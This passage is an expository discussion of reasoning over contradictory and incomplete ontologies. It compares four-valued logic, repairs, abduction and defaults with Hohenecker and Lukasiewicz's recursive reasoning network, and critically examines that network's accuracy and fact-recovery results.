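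The five-line argument from the previous section fails in the four-valued logic. It uses "Alex is a man or a ship" and "Alex is not a man" to conclude that Alex is a ship. But in this logic "Alex is a man" is true as well as false, which is enough to make "Alex is a man or a ship" true even if "Alex is a ship" is not.

The step that fails here, disjunctive syllogism, also fails on consistent data. Suppose we add the rule that every person is a man or a woman, and the data says that Kim is a person and not a woman. A classical reasoner concludes that Kim is a man. The four-valued reasoner doesn't, because it has to allow that "Kim is a woman" could be both true and false, even though nothing in the data suggests this. Some researchers have changed the meaning of "or" to restore this step, but then "Kim is a man" no longer implies "Kim is a man or a woman".

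Many ontology languages, known as Horn logics, don't allow an "or" in a rule's conclusion, so they never rely on this step. However, Bienvenu and colleagues prove that in these languages an ordinary query gets the same answers as it would without the rules that make classes mutually exclusive. Queries therefore return Alex as a man, a woman and a person, without indicating a contradiction.

Their solution is to let users query for a particular truth value. A query for people who are *exactly* men leaves Alex out, and a query for statements with the value "both" returns records for editors to check. One of their examples is a university database that lists Ann as an associate professor and as head of a chair, which only full professors can be. In classical logic, this contradiction implies every statement, including that Ann is a course. The explanation may be harmless, such as a promotion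 still going through, and "both" is a reasonable way to describe Ann's rank in the meantime.

The editor of the ontology has to word such rules carefully. "No man is a woman" and "no woman is a man" are separate rules in this logic, and if the ontology includes only one of them, only one of Alex's two entries gets the value "both". If the editor instead declares that it is impossible to be both a man and a woman, Alex's data again has no model and the explosion returns.

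Four-valued logic and repairs can also differ in which facts they keep. The faulty ontology from the previous section makes every puppet both human and an object. If someone enters Pinocchio as a puppet, this fact contradicts the ontology by itself, so the only repair deletes it. Four-valued logic keeps "Pinocchio is a puppet" as exactly true and gives "Pinocchio is human" and "Pinocchio is an object" the value "both". The four-valued result is better here because the mistake is in the ontology. Bienvenu and colleagues use a similarly structured example to show that neither approach is simply a more cautious version of the other, and they prove that this holds even when every class in the ontology could have members.

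With the four-valued logic, answering queries over contradictory data in DL-Lite and the Horn logics studied has the same complexity as classical reasoning over consistent data. The data complexity goes up slightly only for more expressive languages such as ALC, which has "or" and full negation, and where classical query answering is already coNP-complete.

### Filling gaps

Neither repairs nor four-valued logic can restore Mary's deleted location, because they add no facts. Haak, Koopmann and colleagues (2026), in *The More the Merrier*, point out that a conclusion can be missing from an inconsistent knowledge base for two reasons. Other facts may block it by conflicting with something it needs, or a fact it needs may be absent. Abduction deals with absent facts. Given an observation that the knowledge base doesn't entail, it looks for a set of facts H, called a hypothesis, such that

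T and A ∪ H together entail the observation.

Suppose the knowledge base doesn't record Mary's location, and someone sees the apple in the kitchen. Since Mary holds the apple, "Mary is in the kitchen" would explain the observation. So would "Tom holds the apple" together with "Tom is in the kitchen". The observation also counts as its own explanation, so users normally exclude trivial hypotheses. They may also limit the vocabulary or ask for the smallest hypothesis. A hypothesis that meets these conditions may still be false, and if nobody has seen the apple, there is no observation to explain.

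Abduction can be combined with repairs. In the main example of Haak and colleagues, a patient has passed out, and a simplified ontology gives two possible causes of a diabetic coma. One is high glucose with an insulin overdose. The other is ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood, with glucose that is either too high or too low. One sensor shows high glucose and another shows low glucose, so there are two repairs. An overdose explains the coma only in the repair with high glucose, so it is a hypothesis under brave semantics but not under AR. Ketoacidosis explains the coma in both repairs, so a cautious doctor would look into it first.

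Deciding whether a hypothesis exists is easy in DL-Lite. In EL⊥ under AR semantics, it is coNP-complete, or Σ₂ᵖ-complete if trivial hypotheses are excluded. In a follow-up paper, Haak and colleagues found that combining several requirements often makes the problem no harder than the most demanding requirement alone.

Default rules fill gaps without requiring an observation. A default has the form "if this holds, and nothing indicates otherwise, conclude that". One example is "if somebody is holding food, and nothing indicates that they are elsewhere, conclude that they are in the kitchen". After the deletion, the reasoner uses this default to conclude that Mary is in the kitchen, and then uses the ordinary rules to conclude that the apple is there too. If an editor later adds that Mary is in the garden, the reasoner withdraws both conclusions. Two defaults can also support different rooms,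 and the user then has to decide whether to accept conclusions that follow from either default or only those that follow from both, much as with brave and AR semantics.

Weighted or probabilistic rules also give each guess a strength. Suppose one rule puts a person holding food in the kitchen with probability 0.6, and another independently puts a person wearing an apron there with probability 0.5. Mary is holding an apple and wearing an apron. The chance that neither rule puts her in the kitchen is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so she is there with probability at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The apple is there with the same probability, because held things are always with their holders. If that rule were only 90% reliable, the probability for the apple would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

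The result is only as accurate as the 0.6 and the 0.5. People usually estimate such numbers from cases where the location is recorded, which may differ from cases where it is missing. Wikidata's missing birthplaces, for example, are not a random sample. A program that estimates its rule weights from data is also partly a learned reasoner. Exact calculation can be slow, because 30 uncertain rules can succeed or fail in 2³⁰ combinations.

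### Is tolerance too expensive?

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz knew about repairs and paraconsistent logics when they proposed their neural network, but they argued that these methods are "quite limited in practice" because, outside special cases, the powerful ones are harder to compute than ordinary reasoning over consistent data. Their network's running time grows only linearly with the number of facts, whether or not the facts conflict.

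The objection is correct for AR. In DL-Lite, query answering under AR is coNP-complete, while ordinary query answering over consistent data is in AC⁰. Handling priorities also takes a lot of computation.

The objection about computing time is much weaker for IAR and brave semantics, which are in AC⁰ for DL-Lite, just as ordinary query answering is. DL-Lite matters in practice because it is the basis of a web standard. But the rules that Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz work with are not DL-Lite rules. Under one of them, a place inside a region is also inside whatever contains that region, and a chain of such steps can be as long as the data allows. A conflict can then involve any number of facts, and the quick way of finding all the conflicts may no longer work. The ORBITS paper by Bienvenu and Bourgaux shows that AR and IAR are never harder than coNP in languages where consistency checks and ordinary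 queries take polynomial time, but this still allows a large increase in computing time.

The objection does not hold for four-valued logic in Horn languages, where tolerating contradictions does not increase computational complexity. The rules in Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's paper are also Horn rules. A program can apply them to contradictory facts in polynomial time by leaving out the constraints, as the simple rule-applying program in the previous section did. The user then loses information, because the program may affirm both sides of a contradiction.

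It would also be fairer to compare a linear-time network with fast symbolic approximations than with an exact method. If coNP-complete problems have no fast exact algorithm, as nearly everyone in the field believes, such a network can't give the right AR answer on every input, and it wasn't trained to. One symbolic approximation, IAR without priorities, misses some AR answers but never returns one that AR would reject. A network can make both kinds of mistake, and its users can't tell which answers are affected.

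Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz didn't run that comparison. They compared their system only with the Neural Theorem Prover, another neural method, on clean toy data. When their journal article appeared, CQAPri had existed for six years and CAvSAT for one. Their argument about computational demands is a fair reason to look for alternatives to exact AR reasoning over large, tangled data, but it doesn't show that symbolic methods in general can't handle contradictions.

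### Defects that deduction can't fix

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz have a stronger case for missing facts that nothing else entails, since no deductive method, however fast, can recover them. Abduction, defaults and weighted rules can suggest Mary's location, but the premises don't guarantee their answers. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz themselves say that recovering such a fact is, strictly speaking, prediction rather than reasoning.

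These methods also can't detect wrong facts that cause no conflict. If the data wrongly places Mary in the kitchen and nothing contradicts it, the only repair is the complete set of facts. IAR, AR and brave semantics all accept the error, and the four-valued logic assigns it the value "exactly true". Priorities don't help, because they only compare conflicting facts.

Deduction can stop a conflict from spreading, but it can't determine which entry is correct unless somebody supplies a preference. In Alex's case, AR and IAR return neither the entry that Alex is a man nor the entry that Alex is a woman. If one of them was correct, the answers now omit a true fact that was in the database.

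## How does a neural network learn to reason over a knowledge base?

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz designed the recursive reasoning network (RRN), which never receives the rules that symbolic methods start from. They train it on thousands of small knowledge bases that share one ontology, together with the correct answers to queries about each. After training, a user can supply new facts about new individuals and ask whether any given triple is true.

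Researchers who combine logic with neural networks typically build the rules into the network instead of leaving it to learn them. As *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes it, an algorithm translates the rules into the network's structure and starting parameters, and ideally a theorem shows that the network can reason with them. No such theorem covers the RRN, so only testing can show how well it has learned the rules.

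### From facts to vectors

The RRN represents each individual by an embedding, a vector of 100 to 300 numbers meant to hold everything the knowledge base states or implies about that individual. To initialize each vector, the program draws every number uniformly at random between −1 and 1, then scales the vector to length 1. It doesn't use the individual's name, so only the pattern of facts about an individual can affect the answers.

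The program then goes through the facts one at a time. For "Mary is in the kitchen", it looks up the vectors for Mary and the kitchen and changes both. Each relation has its own trained parameters for this, with one set for the subject and another for the object. The subject's vector changes in four steps:

1. g = σ(V₁e_s + V₂e_o)
2. c = ReLU(W₁e_s + W₂e_o + e_s(e_o · w))
3. u = e_s + c ∘ g
4. new e_s = u / ‖u‖

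Here e_s and e_o are the current vectors of the subject and the object. Training sets the entries of the square matrices V₁, V₂, W₁ and W₂ and of the vector w. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative entries with 0. The symbol · is the dot product, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ‖u‖ is the length of u.

The vector c is a candidate change, and g is a gate that sets how much of each entry in c gets through. Step 3 adds the gated change to the old vector, and step 4 scales the result back to length 1.

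As a small example, suppose Mary's vector is (1, 0) and the kitchen's is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that V₁ and W₁ multiply a vector by −1, V₂ multiplies it by 2, W₂ leaves it unchanged, and w is (1, −1).

- **Gate:** (−1, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (0.2, 1.6), which σ turns into (0.550, 0.832).
- **Candidate:** e_o · w = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the last term is (−0.2, 0). The sum is (−1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) + (−0.2, 0) = (−0.6, 0.8), and ReLU cuts this to (0, 0.8).
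- **Addition:** the gated change is (0, 0.666), which gives (1, 0.666).
- **Rescaling:** this vector has length 1.201, so Mary's new vector is about (0.83, 0.55).

The two vectors were about 53 degrees apart and are now less than 20 degrees apart. The kitchen's vector changes at the same time, using its own parameters and Mary's old vector. In a real RRN, being close together need not mean "is in", because the meaning of a position depends on the prediction networks, which come later.

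Facts about classes need only one vector, that of the individual. The program joins it to a list with one entry per class. Each entry is 1 if there is a fact that the individual belongs to the class, −1 if there is a fact that it doesn't, and 0 if there is neither. The program treats a negated relation such as "is not in" as a separate relation with its own parameters. Training can set these parameters only if the samples contain negated facts, and the samples that Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz took from DBpedia and from Claros, a catalogue of archaeological artefacts, contain none.

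### Why the network reads the facts several times

Each update involves only one fact, but many conclusions depend on several. Suppose the program reads "Mary holds the apple" before "Mary is in the kitchen". When it updates the apple's vector, Mary's vector doesn't yet contain her location, so the update can't add that location to the apple's vector. On a second pass through the facts, it can. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz used between two and seven passes depending on the dataset, including five for DBpedia and Claros.

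Each fact causes at most one update per pass, and the number of passes is fixed, so the running time grows linearly with the number of facts. But the program may stop before the information has finished spreading. For example, if fifty regions are nested one inside the next and the facts come in the worst order, information moves only one link per pass, so five passes are too few to connect the innermost region to the outermost. A symbolic program for if-then rules instead continues until a pass adds nothing new.

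The practical gain in speed is harder to judge. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz (2017), in *Deep Learning for Ontology Reasoning*, compared an earlier version of their network with published times for RDFox, a fast symbolic reasoner. The network processed the Claros facts in 28 seconds, compared with 2,062 for RDFox, and the DBpedia facts in 69 seconds, compared with 143. However, it loaded the data more slowly, so its total time on DBpedia was 505 seconds, compared with 417 for RDFox. The network also ran on a graphics processor, and the times exclude three to four days of training.

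### From vectors to answers

To answer a query, the program passes the final vectors to a small prediction network. One network handles all the classes, and each relation has its own. The network for "is in" takes the vectors of Mary and the kitchen and returns the probability that Mary is in the kitchen. A probability of 50% or more counts as "true". The prediction networks don't receive the facts themselves, so any reasoning has to happen earlier, while the vectors are being updated.

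A separate prediction network for each relation turned out to be essential. When Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz used a single network for all relations, accuracy on inferable relations fell to between 56% and 64% on their three datasets with large vocabularies. But separate networks make the model large. With vectors of 300 numbers and the 518 relations in the DBpedia data, the parameters for updates alone can number about 373 million.

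### Training on a symbolic reasoner's answers

An RRN works for only one ontology. For each ontology, Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz prepared 5,000 sample knowledge bases for training and set others aside for testing. To make a DBpedia sample, they picked a random individual, followed links until they had 200 individuals, and kept all the triples among them. A symbolic reasoner then derived everything that follows from those triples.

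In each training step, the program builds the vectors for one sample and predicts whether the specified and inferable triples are true. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce an error measure that penalises confident wrong answers most heavily.

DBpedia and Claros contain only true triples, and a network trained only on these would learn to answer "true" to everything. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz therefore made one false triple for each true one by randomly replacing its subject or object, so that "Mary is in the kitchen" might become "Mary is in the apple". They used the symbolic reasoner to check that adding the false triples caused no inconsistency. They made new false triples on every training pass.

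An altered triple that the sample doesn't entail may be unknown rather than false, and the label "false" comes from the local closed-world assumption. A random change could even produce a true triple, such as Marie Curie's missing French citizenship, which would then be labeled false. Many other altered triples are absurd, which makes them easier to reject than a plausible error, such as the wrong city as someone's birthplace.

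Changing the ontology means training a new network, which took about a week for each real-world dataset on unoptimised code. Training doesn't require real facts, though. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a biomedical ontology, has no facts about individuals, so Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz generated random facts that were consistent with it. Artificial data also lets the trainer ensure that every rule comes up often enough, whereas real data tends to use some rules much more than others.

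### How accurate it was on clean data

These are the 2020 results on undamaged test samples:

| Dataset | Accuracy, inferable classes | Accuracy, inferable relations | F1, inferable relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.962 |
| Claros | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.997 |
| UMLS | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.989 |
| Family trees | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.976 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the network finds most of the true triples and most of its "true" answers are right.

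These were strong results for their time. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz cite a rival neural reasoner whose best accuracy was 96%, though on different data. A symbolic reasoner supplied the correct answers for the RRN's test, so on clean data the RRN can at best match its score of 100%. The case for using the RRN therefore depends on its speed and its accuracy on damaged data.

Most of the inferable relations in the tests are false, so accuracy should also be compared with the score of a program that always answers "no". In their preprint, Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz count about 62,300 true and 367,700 false inferable relations in the DBpedia test data. Such a program would be right 85.5% of the time on this data, so the RRN's 98.9% is a real achievement, but smaller than it looks.

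The family trees are a more extreme case. Only 958 of 564,752 queries about boy second cousins have the answer "yes", so always answering "no" would be 99.8% accurate. The network was 99.9% accurate and found practically all of the second cousins, but its F1 was 0.769, which implies that almost four in ten of the pairs it labelled as second cousins were not.

The same comparison also matters when judging the effect of repeated passes. The table gives accuracy on family relations that take one to five steps to infer. The last column is calculated from the counts of true and false triples in Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz.

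| Relation | Steps | 1 pass | 2 passes | 5 passes | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 1 | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Sister | 2 | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Great-grandson | 3 | 92.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Girl cousin | 4 | 91.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Boy first cousin once removed | 5 | 94.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

More passes clearly help, especially with relations that take more steps. After one pass, every accuracy is above 91%, but on the three relations that take the most steps the network still does worse than always answering "no". So these accuracies don't show that the network learns to use several rules at once, although Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz take them as a sign that it does.

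A network that is highly accurate on selected queries could still produce many false triples if it had to list everything that follows from the knowledge base. A DBpedia sample with 200 individuals and 518 relations has 20.7 million possible relation triples, of which about 156 on average are true and inferable. If the network wrongly accepted one in 10,000 of the rest, it would add about 2,000 false triples.

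### Why it always answers

A contradiction can't interrupt the RRN's calculation, because no step checks whether the facts agree. Unlike a full classical reasoner, the RRN doesn't look for a model. If the facts place Mary in both the kitchen and the bedroom, the program changes her vector twice on each pass, once for each fact. Her final vector still has length 1, and the prediction network still turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

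The same is true when the facts don't answer the query. The pear with no stated location still has a vector, so the network computes a probability for "Is the pear in the kitchen?" and returns "yes" or "no". Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz describe this number as the probability that the triple is true, not that it is entailed, because the network returns one even if the facts and rules neither prove nor refute the triple.

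For a negated relation, the program subtracts the probability from 1. If "Mary is in the kitchen" gets 0.7, "Mary is not in the kitchen" gets 0.3. The output therefore has no equivalent of four-valued logic's "both" and "nothing", so a user can't tell from it whether the facts conflicted.

This prevents the network from confidently answering "yes" to both a fact and its negation, but it doesn't enforce the other constraints. "Mary is in the kitchen" and "Mary is in the bedroom" are separate queries, and both could get 0.9. Training on consistent samples makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

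The 2017 version by Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz had "unknown" as a separate answer, alongside true and false. Its accuracy on relations was lower, at 96.1% on DBpedia and 95.5% on Claros, but the third answer may not be the reason, because the data and the network's design also differed.

A programmer could also treat RRN outputs near 50% as "unknown", although the network isn't trained to return 50% when a query is unsettled. Many of the randomly altered triples were unsettled, and training pushed their probabilities towards 0.

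### Where correct answers could come from

When a fact is missing or contradicted, the network can do better than guessing only if the rest of the data contains evidence for the right answer.

One possibility is that the network uses redundant evidence. Suppose Mary's location is missing, but she is holding an apple and a cup, and the facts place both in the kitchen. The ontology lets a reasoner infer the location of held things from their holder's location, but not the reverse. Still, the locations of the apple and cup are good evidence that Mary is in the kitchen, and a network could learn to use it if holders and the things they hold usually share a location in its training data. The same evidence would help if a fact placed Mary in the bedroom. If the only facts about her were that she is in the kitchen and that she is in the bedroom, the network would have little basis for choosing between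 them.

The network may instead learn a regularity in the domain that the rules leave out. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz tested something like this with a dataset of countries' borders and regions. In the hardest version, they removed the locations of 20 countries from each sample, along with the regions of those countries' neighbours, so the ontology alone could not settle every answer. The network still accepted 98.1% of the 800 true locations in the test. It had trained on 5,000 samples of the same world map without the test countries, so it had many chances to learn how regions usually fit together.

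The DBpedia and Claros networks had no such practice, because every true triple in their training was either specified or inferable. Training therefore never rewarded them for guessing a fact that the sample didn't entail. If anything, the altered triples taught them to reject such guesses. Any ability to fill gaps is therefore a by-product of learning to deduce. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz later deleted some facts from these datasets and added negations of others, without retraining the networks.

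Regularities also work best for typical cases. A network that has learned that people usually have one citizenship would be right about most people but wrong about those who have had more than one, such as Marie Curie.

### What users give up

Unlike a symbolic reasoner, the RRN can't show which facts and rules led to a conclusion. Each update blends a fact into vectors that already contain many others, which Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz say makes inferences hard to trace. If the network wrongly places the apple in the bedroom, an editor has no derivation to follow back to the faulty triple.

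Users also lose the guarantee that true facts and rules lead only to true conclusions. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju, 2023), a survey of learned reasoners, notes that these systems are neither sound nor complete, so they can accept statements that don't follow and miss ones that do. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz accept this limit. They rule out safety-critical uses such as verifying the controls of a nuclear power plant, and suggest answering questions over the web instead.

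Two runs on the same facts can produce different probabilities, because the starting vectors are random and the facts can come in any order. A program can save and reuse the vectors, but that only preserves whichever answers the first run produced.

### Other designs and later work

Some learned reasoners take the ontology as part of their input, so they don't need retraining for each one. The survey by Singh and colleagues describes a memory network by Ebrahimi and colleagues that replaces all names with standard ones, so only the structure of the facts and axioms matters. It could work on ontologies it hadn't trained on, but it handled at most 1,000 triples at a time. Makni and Hendler built a network that translates a whole graph of facts into a graph of conclusions, and later developed a version with colleagues that also generates justifications. A separate network can therefore produce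 an explanation, but the explanation is also a prediction.

Geometric methods represent classes as shapes. In BoxEL, which the survey also covers, each class is a box and each individual is a point that should lie inside the boxes of its classes. Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the arrangement of boxes and points violates the axioms. If the loss reaches zero, the arrangement is a model of the ontology in the logical sense. Contradictory facts have no model, so the loss could never reach zero on them, but training would still produce an arrangement.

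More recent designs are meant to recover some of the guarantees. *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* (2024) proves that its embeddings capture every triple that the facts and rules entail, provided the updates continue until nothing changes. The RRN drops this condition to keep its running time linear.

Other methods build the ontology into the network. Lazzari and Presutti (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, turn an ontology into a circuit, a fixed network of calculations that a neural classifier can train with, and report that the classifier's predictions are reliably consistent with the ontology. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) extends this approach to a much more expressive language and criticises methods that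 embed an ontology in a continuous space for abandoning classical entailment. *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) still learns relations from data, but it assigns individual neurons to entities, relations and chains of relations instead of combining everything into one vector per individual.

There is still little research on networks that learn deduction purely by imitation. When *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (2024) reviewed neural methods for ontology reasoning, the most recent ones it found were the RRN and Makni and Hendler's network from 2019. *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, by Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, searched the literature up to February 2026 and covers 63 systems that combine neural and symbolic methods. It places only one, ChunfyReasoner from 2023, in its category for networks that approximate a symbolic reasoner's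 full set of conclusions. The review also lists a reasoner that Kamdem Teyou and colleagues built and tested on incomplete and inconsistent data, but it concludes that researchers generally still do too little to evaluate logical correctness and robustness.

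## Can a learned reasoner recover a fact that has been removed?

To test the RRN on missing facts, Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz used the networks they had already trained on DBpedia and Claros. Each dataset had 500 test samples with 200 individuals each. For every sample, they did the following:

1. Pick at random a fact that a symbolic reasoner can't infer from the others.
2. Delete it.
3. Give the trained network the remaining facts.
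4. Ask the network whether the deleted triple is true.

The network recovered 169 of 500 deleted facts (33.8%) on DBpedia and 192 of 500 (38.4%) on Claros. With so few deletions, the difference between the two datasets could be due to chance.

Neither dataset states any class memberships, so every deleted fact was a relation between two individuals, such as a person and a birthplace. The query named both individuals, so in the running example the network would have to confirm that Mary is in the kitchen rather than work out where she is.

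Each deletion removed less than 0.2% of the stated facts in an average test sample, which has about 630 on DBpedia and 540 on Claros. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz report that none of their overall accuracies fell by more than 0.9 (presumably percentage points), but a large drop would have been surprising with so little missing.

### Prediction against deduction

A deductive reasoner is bound to score zero on this test because, unlike the program that scored 33.8%, it isn't free to guess. When Mary's location is missing, the correct answer for an open-world reasoner is "unknown", which the test counts as a failure.

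The recovered facts are mistakes under the formal definition of the RRN's task. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz define the goal as a network that answers "yes" exactly when the facts and rules entail the queried triple. After the deletion, the remaining facts and rules don't entail the missing triple, so a network that had learned the task perfectly would recover nothing, like the symbolic reasoner it imitates. Under the local closed-world assumption, the correct answer can even be a definite "no".

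Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz acknowledge that recovering such facts is prediction rather than reasoning, but say that users often want both. This is fair, since someone looking for the apple would rather have a good guess than no answer. But if the task is prediction, the RRN should be compared with other prediction programs.

### Hits and false alarms

The 33.8% is a hit rate, measured only on true facts. A program that answered "true" to every query would score 100%.

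The RRN is clearly not such a program. Based on its accuracy and the counts in the preprint by Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz, it made about 4,700 errors on inferable relations in the undamaged DBpedia data. Even if every error was a false triple it accepted, it would have accepted only 1.3% of the false triples, and the same calculation for Claros also gives 1.3%. The network therefore accepted deleted facts at least 25 times as often as false triples, which is good evidence that it used clues to the deleted facts in the remaining data.

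However, those false triples came from random alterations, and many are easy to reject. A network can reject "Mary is in the apple" if it has learned that nothing is in an apple. When "Mary is in the garden" is false, it is harder to reject, because it has the same relation but the right kinds of individuals. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz report no false-alarm rate for triples like that.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A tester deletes 500 true triples and adds 20 plausible false triples for each, or 10,000 false triples in total. Four imaginary networks then classify all 10,500 triples.

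| Network (invented) | Deleted facts accepted | False triples accepted | Share of "true" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 (34%) | 100 (1%) | 63% |
| B | 170 (34%) | 500 (5%) | 25% |
| C | 170 (34%) | 3,400 (34%) | 5% |
| D, always "true" | 500 (100%) | 10,000 (100%) | 5% |

Although A, B and C have the same hit rate, an editor could make good use of A's suggestions, while C's are no better than triples chosen at random. The results also depend on the 50% cut-off for answering "true". Lowering it to 20% would usually lead a network to recover more deleted facts but also accept more false ones, so it's best to report both rates at several cut-offs.

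### What a simpler program would score

Even if we knew the false-alarm rate, 33.8% would be hard to judge without a simple method's score for comparison. One simple method is to guess the most common value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of the 500 deleted facts give a person's country, and that 140 of these name the United States. A program that accepts the United States as anyone's country and rejects everything else would recover 28% of the deleted facts without using any information about the person.

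The RRN doesn't use names, so it can't recognize the United States from its training. But a country that many people in a sample link to gets many updates, and the network could learn to classify further links to such individuals as true. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, found that popularity had a large effect on two other programs, which predict missing triples. Both were much more accurate on triples with common entities and relations. Moon and colleagues point out that users often care more about the rare cases, such as little-studied genes in a drug-discovery database.

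Near-copies of some deleted facts may also have remained in the sample. *OMNIA* (2026), which uses language models to complete knowledge graphs, notes that the well-known benchmark FB15k contained many pairs of inverse relations, which inflated the scores of programs tested on it. Suppose the deleted triple is that Marie is married to Pierre, and the sample still states that Pierre is married to Marie. If the ontology doesn't declare marriage symmetric, a symbolic reasoner can't restore the triple, but a network trained on many couples may well do so. An editor could get the same result by adding a rule that marriage is symmetric. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz give only the two totals, so it's unclear how many of the recovered facts had near-copies.

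A stronger baseline would be a link predictor, a program that uses a graph's existing triples to learn which others are likely. TransE, one of the simplest, gives each individual a vector and represents each relation as a shift, so that Mary's vector plus the shift for "is in" should be close to the kitchen's vector. If TransE recovered a third of the same facts with as few false alarms, the RRN's training in deduction would not have improved its ability to fill gaps. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz did not run a link predictor on the damaged DBpedia and Claros samples.

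### How training discouraged good guesses

The RRN's design might also be able to do better than 33.8%, since some of the randomly altered triples that Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz labelled false in training may have been true but unstated. Their consistency check can't catch these, because a true triple doesn't contradict other true facts if the rules are sound.

*How Many and How Much?* (2026) studies this problem in link predictors and estimates how often such labels are wrong. Suppose a knowledge base records the same share ε of the true facts everywhere. If it lists d citizens of France, a simple estimate of the real number is d/ε. Among n individuals, n − d are not listed, and the share of these who are French citizens after all is

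(d/ε − d) / (n − d).

Suppose a sample of 200 individuals records half of the true facts, so ε = 0.5. If it lists 40 French citizens, there are really about 80, and the other 40 are among the 160 individuals not listed. Replacing the subject of "Marie is a citizen of France" with one of those 160 at random would produce a true triple about 25% of the time. Replacing the object is much safer. If the sample lists only one of Marie's two citizenships, just one of the 199 other individuals would make the triple true, so the risk is about 0.5%.

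The wrong labels therefore fall mostly on common values, which are also the easiest to guess. Assuming that ε is the same everywhere is rough, since Kronk found that Wikidata's gaps are uneven. But the difference between the two cases is large enough that it would remain despite some error in that assumption.

The correctly labelled examples also discouraged the network from guessing. They were triples that, like a deleted fact, were neither entailed nor excluded by the other facts and rules, and they were always labelled "false". This probably lowered both the network's hit rate and its false-alarm rate.

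### Why the countries were easy

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's countries dataset shows what the same design can do with practice at filling gaps. It comes in three versions of increasing difficulty, which delete different information about the 20 test countries in each sample:

- **S1** deletes each country's region but keeps its subregion. If France is in Western Europe and Western Europe is in Europe, then France is in Europe, so deduction is enough.
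- **S2** deletes both the region and the subregion, leaving only the country's neighbours as evidence.
- **S3** also deletes the regions of those neighbours.

The ontology has a rule that a country is located wherever its neighbour is. This gives the right result for Belgium, which borders Luxembourg, but as Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz point out, it fails for Spain, which is not in the same subregion as France. A symbolic program that applied the rule strictly would put Spain in Western Europe with France. Someone looking at the map could do better by going with the majority of Spain's neighbours, since Portugal and Andorra are both in Southern Europe.

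The RRN did extremely well on the versions where deduction isn't enough:

| Test | True facts queried | Hit rate | False triples queried | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S2 | 800 | 98.6% | 10,800 | 0.1% |
| Countries S3 | 800 | 98.1% | 10,800 | 0.2% |
| DBpedia, deleted facts | 500 | 33.8% | none reported | unknown |
| Claros, deleted facts | 500 | 38.4% | none reported | unknown |

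The false-alarm rates for the countries are much more informative than the 1.3% on randomly altered triples, because the test covers all 29 possible locations (6 regions and 23 subregions) for each country. Every country has exactly one region and one subregion, so two locations are right and the other 27 are wrong. The S3 rates in the table imply that about 97% of the locations the network accepted were right. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz also give an F1 of 0.930 for the same relation, which implies a figure closer to 88%. Their numbers don't quite agree, but either would be a strong result.

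Geography makes this kind of recovery unusually easy. Neighbouring countries are usually in the same region, and Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz made sure that every test country had at least one neighbour outside the test set. S3 also adds less difficulty than it seems to, because the neighbours keep their subregions, which determine their regions. Most importantly, the network was trained on the rest of the same map, with similar gaps and the correct answers supplied.

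A DBpedia sample offers none of these guarantees. There are 518 relations, many of which allow several values, and each sample is a different piece of the graph. If the deleted triple was the only fact about a person, that person's vector keeps its random initial values, and the network has no information specific to that person. The 98% hit rate on countries is therefore a poor guide to how the network would perform elsewhere.

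The countries tests also include the only direct comparison with another system on facts that the ontology can't settle. The Neural Theorem Prover, which searches for proofs and counts similar symbols as partial matches, had an accuracy of 89.0% on S2 and 87.5% on S3, against 99.9% and 99.8% for the RRN. But a program that always answered "no" would be right on 10,800 of the 11,600 queries, or 93.1%, without finding a single location. If both systems answered the same queries, the Neural Theorem Prover was less accurate than that program. A majority vote among each country's neighbours would have been a more demanding comparison.

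### Scoring guesses when the truth is incomplete

Outside a closed domain like the map, a tester who adds false triples can't be sure that they are false, so a predicted link scored as an error may later prove to be a real discovery. *HyGRAIL* (2026), which searches knowledge graphs for scientific hypotheses, samples unlinked pairs as its negative cases but calls their labels "closed-world evaluation labels rather than definitive scientific invalidity".

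Testers often score rankings instead of yes-or-no answers. The tester removes one end of a triple, the program ranks every individual as a possible replacement, and the score depends on how high the deleted one ranks. A program can't do well by saying "true" to everything, because when all candidates tie, testers usually give the correct one a middle rank.

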